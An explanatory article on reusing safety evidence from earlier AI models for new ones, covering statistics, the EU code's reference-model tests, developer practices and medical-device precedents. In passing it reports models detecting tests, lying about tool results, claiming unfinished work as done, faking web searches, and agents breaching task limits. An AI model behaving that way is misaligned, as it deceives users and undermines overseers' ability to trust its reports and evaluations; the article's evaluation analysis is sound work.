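# Transferring safety evidence from earlier models and other deployments to a new AI system

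## What does it mean to carry safety evidence over to a new system?

Transferring safety evidence means using data on how one AI system has behaved to support a claim about how another will behave. The systems are usually chatbots or coding assistants built on large language models. On the day of release, the new model has answered hardly any real users, while its predecessor has a long record with them, which the developer would like to use as evidence about the new model. How much weight that record should get is partly a statistical question. Medical regulators have faced this question for longer than AI developers have, since they must decide what trials of an older device show about a newer one, or what trials in adults show about children.

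*Source evidence* is safety data from an earlier model or from another deployment. The *target system* is the new system, with its own users, that someone wants to make a safety claim about. The claim usually concerns a *harm rate*, which is how often a defined failure occurs per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. *Borrowing* means letting source evidence influence the estimate for the target system.

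Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured harm rates in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, they counted 3.7 replies with disallowed self-harm content, 63.4 with harassment and 110.2 with disallowed sexual content. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, labelled the last reply in each sampled conversation. A stricter grader would have found higher rates in the same conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a measured harm rate depends on the test as well as the model. Changing how the tester elicits harm, scores replies or draws the sample, or which threat the test covers, changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

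### What can change between the old system and the new one

The system that produced the evidence can differ from the new one in its model, its users, and the components around the model. A different model has different weights, either from a new training run or from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data). Different users make different requests. The components around the model include the tools it can call, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

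The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the mix of users has changed, and the old data show which kind of user each result came from, a developer may be able to *reweight* the old results, which means recomputing them to match the new mix. Reweighting can't correct for a change in how the model responds to each kind of user. A new tool can also cause failures that were impossible in the old system, and no reanalysis of the old data will reveal them.

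These changes seldom come one at a time. Williams and colleagues caution that a more capable model may attract new kinds of use, so past traffic can be a poor guide to future traffic. They also tracked weekly harm rates within single deployments, where the model stayed the same, but found the result hard to interpret because OpenAI had updated system prompts in the meantime. A firm that builds its product on another company's model has even less control, because the supplier may update the model without notice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) singles out this problem because it breaks the assumption that a system stays as it was when somebody assessed it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, lists many such changes, including a replaced model, a recalibrated sensor, new users and altered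 cloud services. Its warning that a claim about a deployment can lapse without any obvious failure also applies to chatbots.

Whether safety evidence carries over to a new system is a question of what experimenters call external validity, meaning the people, tasks and settings to which a finding applies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the fairly strict position that a single study provides evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. Under the same guidelines, researchers should also state what additional evidence would extend a finding to other settings. Reusing earlier evidence is justified roughly to the extent that a developer can produce that additional evidence.

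### Why developers borrow

Developers carry safety evidence over mainly because they have little time to test each new system. OpenAI, for example, put four GPT-5-series deployments into ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

Tests before release are also a poor substitute for real use. Williams and colleagues give several reasons: test suites cover too narrow a range of uses, testers choose many prompts because they are likely to provoke a failure, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently. When they had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The developer sees users' real mix of requests only after release, too late for that data to inform the decision to release.

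A larger test does not solve this problem. Kaur argues that harmful replies might cluster on prompts that real users send all the time but the test almost never draws. In that case, a test that finds no harmful replies puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment, however large the test is. Setting a limit requires assuming some link between test prompts and real ones. Kaur compared two standard sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so the test prompts may still resemble what real attackers send.

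The harms are also rare. Suppose that *n* independent turns produce no harmful reply. If the true harm rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for *n* above 30, at a time when some were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations.

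Under this rule, AI tests must be very large to show that failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That is 570 per 100,000, about 150 times the self-harm rate of GPT-5.4 (own arithmetic). Lowering the bound to 5 per 100,000 would take 60,000 independent clean turns (own arithmetic). Test prompts are often not independent, because they come in families built from one template, and members of a family tend to fail or pass together. Kaur calculates that prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, carry only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. Turns from the same conversation are presumably correlated too. Even very large samples are too small to detect the rarest failures reliably. Williams and colleagues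 give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of 1 million would miss about nine times out of ten (own arithmetic).

Compared with numbers like these, a predecessor's record of several hundred thousand real turns looks very attractive. Makers of medical devices are in a similar position. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010), good data on earlier generations of a device may justify a smaller or shorter trial of the new one. The reasoning is that devices mostly work by physical and local means, so their effects can be predictable when the modifications are minor. This reasoning applies poorly to language models. As Lee and colleagues stress, developers discover what a model can do after training it, and it is hard to certify a modification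 as minor before knowing its effects.

### Sampling error and bias

An estimate from old data can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. *Sampling error* comes from chance, since another batch of turns from the same system would have contained a few more or fewer harmful replies. *Bias* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data from the old system, because that system differs from the new one.

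Collecting more data from an earlier system reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the bias that comes from measuring a different system. For example, a teacher might want to know the average height of her class but only be able to measure the pupils next door, who are a year older. If she measures three of them, one very tall child will distort the average. If she measures thirty, the average will be more stable, but it will still reflect the height of the older class. Measuring the rest of that year group would only make her more certain of the wrong figure.

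*Mean squared error* puts both on one scale. It is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, over imagined repetitions of the whole exercise, and it obeys a simple identity:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance is the square of the typical sampling error (the standard deviation). The identity holds because every miss is the sum of a chance part, which averages zero, and a constant part, the bias. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term that averages zero.

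Suppose, using invented figures, that an old record gives an estimate of the target system's harm rate with a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000 and a bias of 10 per 100,000. Its mean squared error is 9 + 100 = 109. Four times as much old data would halve the standard deviation but reduce the error only to 102.25. A small sample from the target system itself, with a standard deviation of 10 and no bias, has a lower error than either, at 100. At similar harm rates, that sample would need only about a tenth as many turns as the original record. If the old record's bias were 2 instead of 10, its error would be 13, far below the small sample's. A developer can estimate the sampling error from the counts, but the bias depends on the target system's true harm rate, which is unknown.

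### Priors and exchangeability

Most formal methods of borrowing are Bayesian. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the harm rate before the new data come in. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at each possible harm rate, to produce an updated distribution called the *posterior*. In an example from the FDA's device guidance, the prior probability that a serious adverse event affects more than 40% of patients is about 38%. After one event among ten patients, it drops to about 4%.

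In borrowing, source evidence supplies the prior, and a large body of it produces a very strong prior. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the effect of using adult trials at full weight as the prior for a trial in children. The adult data would already meet the usual criteria for success by themselves, and they would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were. One way to weaken such a prior is to multiply the weight of the source evidence by a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1.

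Leaving out the old data does not make an analysis neutral either, at least when events are rare. Statisticians use several priors to express ignorance, and these can give different estimates when the data contain no events. Suppose 20,000 turns pass without a harmful reply. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an average estimate of 5 per 100,000; Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice and the one Williams and colleagues use, gives half that, 2.5 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should include all their information in the prior.

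The usual justification for including source evidence in the prior is an assumption of *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect one system's harm rate to be higher than another's. The FDA's device guidance gives the example of two past trials with adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07, and a third about to start. The three are exchangeable if nobody has information suggesting that the new rate will fall below, between or above the old ones. The rates need not be equal. Past and future trials are treated as draws from one wider population of trials, and the old rates show roughly where that population's rates lie and how much they vary.

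Exchangeability depends on what people know, so it fails when they have a reason to expect a difference in a particular direction. The FDA's draft gives the example of a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule. Patients whose tumours carry the molecule should respond better than patients whose tumours lack it, so the two groups are not exchangeable. Similarly, a developer who has trained the new model specifically to refuse more self-harm requests has a reason to expect a lower rate, and one who is opening the product to a more vulnerable group has a reason to expect a higher one. Both FDA documents address this by modelling the known differences first and assuming exchangeability only for the differences that remain. Judging whether those have no expected direction requires knowledge of the product, so under the device guidance, clinicians and engineers should agree to the assumption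 as well as statisticians.

### A running example

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. An old chatbot produced 60 harmful replies in 300,000 turns, a rate of 20 per 100,000. Adults accounted for 270,000 of the turns and 36 of the harmful replies, or about 13 per 100,000. Teenagers accounted for the other 30,000 turns and 24 harmful replies, or 80 per 100,000.

| Old chatbot | Turns | Harmful replies | Harm rate per 100,000 |
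|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 270,000 | 36 | 13.3 |
| Teenagers | 30,000 | 24 | 80 |
| All users | 300,000 | 60 | 20 |

Its successor runs on a new model, and half of its turns will be with adults and half with teenagers. The two systems are not exchangeable as they stand because, given the table, we would expect the new mix of users to raise the overall rate. Nobody yet knows how the new model will affect the rate within each group.

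The developer will also have a *pilot*, the first small body of data from the target system with its own users, containing 20,000 turns. If the successor matched the old overall rate of 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, the pilot would yield four on average. By chance alone, the count would range from one to eight in about 96 of 100 such pilots, so the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 40 per 100,000 (own arithmetic, treating turns as independent).

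## How do developers and regulators reuse earlier evidence today?

A pilot of 20,000 turns cannot establish the new chatbot's harm rate, so the developer must decide how much to rely on the old chatbot's record. Under current rules, this mostly means comparing models. A developer may skip part of a new model's assessment if the model is close enough to a *reference model*, one that has already been assessed.

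### The EU's tests for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The most detailed rule of this kind for AI is Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and following it is a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025 and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models and only to *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. Every signatory has to assess four of them: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chapter covers everyday harms like those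 in the running example only if the developer identifies them as a systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from the principle that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks. Appendix 2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, also lets a developer rely on the assessment of a different model.

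The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. Normally this means that it has completed the full assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report. However, a model that was on the market before the code was published can qualify without having undergone the code's assessment. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards, which the code presumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

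The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

- In the scenario test, the developer identifies the new model's risks and must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- In the benchmark test, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
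- In the known-differences test, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities (how the model tends to behave) or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Most new flagship models cannot qualify for the status under the benchmark test, since they are usually more capable than anything their developer has assessed before. Smaller models in the same family and minor updates are more likely to qualify. The test also measures only capabilities, although the rate of harm among ordinary users depends heavily on how a model tends to behave. Only the known-differences test covers these tendencies, and Appendix 2 itself requires no measurement that would reveal unknown differences in behaviour.

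Developers must allow for measurement error and gaps in their knowledge with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The appendix gives no figure, but an example shows how wide the margin might have to be. If two models each score around 60% on a 500-question benchmark, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, for each score and about 3.1 points for the difference between them. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 5 points lower than the reference model (own arithmetic, treating the two sets of answers as independent). Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow that margin.

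### What the status is worth

The chapter releases a model with this status from several duties.

| Ordinary duty | When the status removes it |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| Independent evaluators get free access after release | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| The developer updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months | Only if the model has the status for every identified risk |
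| The developer publishes a summary of the model's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | When the model has the status |
| The developer publishes a summary of its safety framework, where needed for the same purpose | Only if all its models have the status |

The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. No clause expressly excuses the developer from its own evaluations. But Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment, which suggests the drafters expected some of this internal work to be reduced as well.

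A reference model can later stop qualifying as one, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months either to find another reference model or to complete everything it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. The developer may have to act sooner if the reference model is involved in a serious incident. The chapter's glossary counts reference models as similar models, and an incident with a similar model is a ground for updating the newer model's report within a "reasonable" time.

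There is no sign that the rule has changed since 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission's page mentioned no amendment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting between signatories and the AI Office. They discussed how to analyse a model's use after release, among other subjects, but the summary does not mention Appendix 2. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a sample framework for developers, but this is example language, not official guidance.

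### Would a change of users fail the tests?

In the running example, teenagers' share of the turns rises from a tenth to a half. Even if the new model treated each group exactly as the old one did, the overall harm rate would more than double (own arithmetic). But the model's benchmark scores, capabilities, propensities and safeguards would stay the same.

A developer could still catch the problem through the scenario test or the clause about other reasonable grounds. The chapter gives some basis for this, since the list of risk sources that the Future of Life Institute reproduces includes the number of end-users, the release strategy, the vulnerability of the affected environment, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model. A material change in how people use a model is also a ground for updating its report, which means repeating the assessment except for the parts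 still appropriate. So a change of users alone can fail the tests, but only if the developer foresees that it matters.

### Can an exempted model become a reference model?

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then exempts model B because it resembles A. Appendix 2 does not directly address whether B can then serve as the reference model for a third model, C, but its wording suggests that B cannot. A reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the code. If A loses its standing as a reference model, the developer may have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced" parts of B's assessment, which implies that B had not completed the full assessment. One could argue that B did complete it by meeting everything the code required given its exemption, but that reading would leave the full assessment requirement with little meaning.

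The answer matters because small differences accumulate. Suppose the old chatbot produces 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, and each of five successive models has a harm rate 10% above the one before. No single increase would show up in a pilot of 20,000 turns, but the fifth model would produce about 32 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, 61% more than the old chatbot (own arithmetic). Comparing every model with A would at least test for the total increase, though a pilot of that size would often miss even that.

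### What OpenAI carries over and what it tests again

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 contains one of the clearest statements about reuse. A system card is a developer's report on a system's safety tests. This one covered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more computing power to reason along several lines in parallel. OpenAI called the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies" for the new setting and did not rerun its safety evaluations, except in biology, where extra computing power could raise the scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold that OpenAI calls High. The exception was sensible because even a small gain near a threshold can change the safeguards a model needs.

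OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models fine-tuned to label content according to a written policy. OpenAI reused its worst-case estimates for the underlying gpt-oss models, reasoning that the fine-tuning had added no biological or cybersecurity data. It reran tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), handling of conflicting instructions, factual errors and social bias. Some results improved and others worsened. On one set of difficult self-harm conversations, for example, the larger model's share of unsafe replies rose from 5% to 13.6%. OpenAI does not recommend these models for chat, but the increase shows why it was worth retesting behaviour after fine-tuning for a seemingly harmless purpose.

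In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It kept the safeguards described in the original GPT-5.6 system card and measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use. The following month it released their successors, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and reported on them in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its new flagship model. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards again but reran most of its tests of capabilities, refusals and alignment (whether a model respects its instructions and limits).

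OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological capability, the level above High, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High capability, and Sol had stayed below the Critical thresholds. This assumes that models that rank lower on the easier tests also rank lower on the harder ones. Astra's results give some reason for caution. It is the most capable model that OpenAI has deployed broadly, but it did worse than Sol on one of the four Critical tests and about the same on another. Neither model reached a Critical threshold, so skipping the tests was probably harmless here, but the same assumption would be riskier for a model close to a threshold.

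GPT-6 Luna was less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol on the biology tests, but it was also somewhat less safe on cybersecurity requests from real chats. In the refusal tests, it scored 0.951 for safety on these requests, compared with 0.983 for Sol. A developer that compared only capabilities would have missed this difference in safety.

A week later, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that run continuously on Astra and work through a user's email, browser and other tools. The model was the same but the deployment was new. OpenAI carried over Astra's biological and cybersecurity classifications and the results of its safety training. It tested again, or for the first time, whatever seemed likely to depend on the agents' persistence:

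- Automated attackers sent 16,600 malicious emails over 100 runs without a recorded success. By the rule of three, this puts the upper bound on successful attacks at about 3% of such runs (own arithmetic).
- OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with time budgets from four minutes to a simulated year and found no meaningful deterioration.
- In a new test, agents worked through a series of tasks with changing limits on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI doubled the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations of those limits rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

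The test with a series of tasks found a problem that grows with the length of the work, so a test of single tasks would have been poorly suited to finding it. Carrying over the cybersecurity classification seems safe, since Astra already had the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Carrying over the biological classification is less obviously safe, because Astra was below Critical in that category and an agent with more time might achieve more. OpenAI had retested gpt-5-thinking-pro for much the same reason.

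Addenda of this kind have become common. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists others for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October 2026 update of GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It therefore includes older models in its current comparisons, sometimes in later versions than the ones it originally assessed.

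### Triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Some developers decide in advance how much a model must change before it needs a fresh assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, required a new comprehensive assessment in two cases. The first was when a model's *effective compute* (training computing power, adjusted for better methods) was at least four times that of the last model comprehensively assessed. The second was when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, Anthropic could rely on the earlier assessment.

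The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on judgement. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version again if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and otherwise keeps relying on the original assessment.

Both sets of triggers concern changes in the model. In the running example, neither set would apply if the developer kept its old model and opened the product to many more teenagers. Anthropic's six-month trigger does cover small changes that accumulate, at least when they come from further training.

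### Is this kind of reuse defensible?

The main argument for reusing earlier evidence is that testing capacity is limited and should go to the models that differ most from their predecessors. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. OpenAI released Astra, the two smaller GPT-6 models and dots within four weeks. Evaluating each release for 20 business days, one after another, would have taken twelve weeks (own arithmetic). A developer could run the evaluations side by side, but only with more staff and outside evaluators, and good evaluators are scarce enough that the chapter excuses developers who search for them and find none. Confirming that a weaker model is weak therefore leaves less time for testing the flagship.

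This argument works only if the developer picks the right models to skip, and outsiders can't check that choice unless they know which models it skipped. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Readers could not tell from the card whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately, had judged the Thinking results to be good proxies, or had not considered the question. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected to the handling of an earlier model, o3-pro, arguing that a company that skips a full assessment should say so.

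One reply is that a "pro" version generally uses the same underlying model. Anyone can approximate the pro version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so a test of the underlying model should already cover what a determined attacker could do. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse but less so for the harm rate among ordinary users, because the selection step changes which replies they see.

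Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the developer's justification for treating a model as similarly safe, so regulators can check claims that the public cannot. But the same status removes the requirements to use outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards and publish a summary. Public scrutiny is therefore weakest for the models whose safety claims rely most on evidence from other models. Developers could remedy this with little effort by publishing their reasons, as OpenAI did in a sentence or two for its decision about gpt-5-thinking-pro.

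### Chains of predecessors in medical devices

US medical-device law has used a similar rule since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can market a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The intended-use requirement is useful, and Appendix 2 lacks one, but the same use can still involve different users.

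A device cleared in this way can serve as the predicate for the next one, so long chains have formed. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced a hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Heneghan and colleagues (2017), in *BMJ Open*, traced 61 vaginal mesh devices back to two products, cleared in 1985 and 1996. The manufacturer of the 1996 product recalled it in 1999, but the devices descended from it did not automatically lose their clearance. Some chains in other product lines begin with devices sold before 1976, which the FDA had never systematically assessed. The EU code's exception for models released before July 2025 creates the same kind of starting point.

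Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA*, studied whether devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had been recalled. They examined 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In a comparison with matched controls, devices with such predicates had about 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for later devices, and 50 of those 104 had a descendant with a Class I recall.

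These figures do not prove that faults passed from one device to the next, since a careless manufacturer or an inherently risky type of device could also produce recalls at several points in a chain. But for a regulator trying to predict recalls, the cause matters less than the association. The predicate's bad record helped predict its successor's, and a procedure that tests only for equivalence can leave that information unused. The EU code is better designed in this respect because when a reference model loses its standing, a six-month deadline begins for every model that relies on it.

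### Accepting or rejecting evidence whole

All these rules amount to a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to reuse an old result. A developer may make these decisions separately for each risk or test, as OpenAI did with dots, and the EU's safety margin makes a "yes" harder to reach when the evidence is uncertain. But each decision either lets the old result replace the missing one at full strength or formally gives it no weight.

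In the running example, a "yes" would mean pooling the old chatbot's 300,000 turns with the pilot's 20,000. The old record would supply 94% of the data, so the pilot could hardly change the estimate. A "no" would leave the developer with only the noisy pilot. A discount factor of 0.1 would fall between the two, with the old record counting as 30,000 turns with 6 harmful replies and supplying 60% of the data (own arithmetic). Drug regulators already discuss this kind of partial borrowing, but the AI rules have no equivalent.

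One practical reason to prefer yes-or-no rules is that officials can enforce them. An official can check whether one benchmark score is higher than another. To defend a discount factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a developer would need to know how much harm rates usually change from one model to the next.

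## How well does one model's record predict the next model's?

Choosing a discount factor requires some idea of how much harm rates usually change between models. The most useful public figures come from Williams and colleagues, who used AI graders to check ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four successive OpenAI "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The table shows how often the graders found each of nine kinds of disallowed content.

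| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
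| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

### The size of the changes

Each category's rate changed three times, for 27 changes in all. Williams and colleagues divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a doubling and a halving both count as a factor of 2. The median change was a factor of 1.5, and 8 of the 27 were a factor of 2 or more (own arithmetic).

The rate for hate rose from 11.4 for GPT-5 to 38.0 for GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 and rose again to 39.0. A developer who assumed each new model would match the previous one would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2 every time. Extrapolating the latest trend would have been even worse, because the rate changed direction at each release.

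Such reversals in direction were common, occurring in 11 of the 18 cases where one change followed another in the same category. There were 14 rises and 13 falls overall (own arithmetic). This fits the assumption of exchangeability fairly well, at least for a developer who knows nothing specific about the new model, although six of the eight largest changes were rises.

Older evidence would not have helped much. For seven of the nine categories, GPT-5.2's rate was closer to GPT-5.4's than the average of the three earlier models was. The differences also accumulate, with a median change of a factor of 2.2 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 (own arithmetic).

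The old records were better at showing which failures are common and which are rare. Sexual content and harassment were the two most frequent categories for each of the last three models, and extremism and self-harm were the two least frequent. The sum of the nine rates was also fairly steady, changing by at most a factor of about 1.2 from one model to the next (own arithmetic). But the sum hid large changes in individual categories. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the rates for hate and harassment rose sharply while the rate for violent wrongdoing fell by almost half.

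Some of these changes are probably due to chance, especially in the rarest categories, though chance can't easily explain the swings in hate. GPT-5's rate for extremism was about one reply in a million, so the roughly eighteenfold increase in GPT-5.1 is based on very few replies. If two models had the same true rate of 5 per 100,000 and a developer sampled 200,000 turns from each, the observed rates would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about four times in ten. At a true rate of 50 per 100,000, this would happen less than once in a hundred (own arithmetic). Leaving out extremism lowers the median change to a factor of about 1.3, with 5 of the remaining 24 changes at a factor of 2 or more (own arithmetic).

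Williams and colleagues also tracked eleven other categories of failure, mostly forms of dishonesty. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median change in their rates was a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for disallowed content (own arithmetic). Lying about tools, which includes misstating or inventing the results of a web search, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000. "Confirmation hacking", in which the model asks needless questions instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6. The rates for concealing uncertainty and for claiming to have finished unfinished work, both around 250, hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume that all failure rates are equally stable, even between the same two models.

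In the running example, the old chatbot's harm rate was 20 per 100,000, based on 60 harmful replies. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 26. If the new model changes the harm rate about as much as OpenAI's releases did, and we ignore the change in users, a change of median size would take the rate to 13 or 30. In about three cases in ten, the rate would fall to 10 or less or rise to 40 or more (own arithmetic). More data from the old chatbot would narrow the sampling interval, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how much the new model changes the rate. The methods for discounting old evidence summarise that uncertainty in one number, the drift variance.

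### Changes within a single deployment

Harm rates also varied while the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. The change between deployments was larger only for the most changeable quarter of cases.

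This is imperfect evidence that replacing the model often matters less than whatever else changes from week to week. Weekly samples are smaller than samples from a whole deployment, so weekly rates vary more by chance. OpenAI also updated the system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, which confuses the comparison. If a harm rate fell in October, the cause might have been a new instruction in the system prompt, a change in what users were asking, or both.

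Which parts of the record a developer can reuse depends on which explanation is right. If users' requests drift over time, recent weeks should resemble the next deployment more closely than older weeks do. If a new system prompt caused the change, data from before the update come from a system that no longer exists, even though the model has kept its name. A developer with a dated log of its updates could compare the weeks immediately before and after each update, but outsiders generally can't.

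The comparison between versions has the same problem. The GPT-5 conversations come from August to November 2025, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The users, the season and the system prompts could all have changed along with the model. The 27 changes therefore reflect every difference between the two deployments. Developers need that combined effect to predict the next deployment's harm rate, but it may overstate or understate the effect of the new model alone.

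Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best guide, although they used a longer period themselves. But if the developer in the running example kept only the last tenth of its record, it would have only 30,000 turns and about 6 harmful replies, and the sampling error would be about three times as large (own arithmetic). Dropping the older weeks could still be worthwhile if they were badly out of date.

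### Other developers, other traffic

All these figures come from one developer and one family of models over about eight months, and they cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, enterprise customers, coding agent Codex and API (the interface through which other companies use its models). A company that builds a medical chatbot on the API would be guessing if it assumed that its own harm rates also change by a median factor of 1.5. That guess might be a reasonable starting point, since the alternative is often to assume no change at all, but the company should expect to revise it.

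The graders, all GPT-5 Thinking, are another source of error, even though OpenAI had checked them before. False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2 harmless replies in every 100,000. A true increase from 2 to 4 harmful replies would then look like an increase from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 (own arithmetic). False alarms therefore make harm rates look steadier than they are. Missed harmful replies don't affect the factor if the grader misses the same share from every model. The worst case is that the grader is less accurate on the new model's style of writing, because the measured harm rate could then change even if the true rate had not.

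### Failures that an old record cannot contain

A new model can fail in ways that earlier models did not, so a record of past failures can mislead even if every familiar failure stays equally common. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, so a user might think the answer came from a source when the model had only done a calculation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate rose from 11.0 such replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 35.2 for GPT-5.4.

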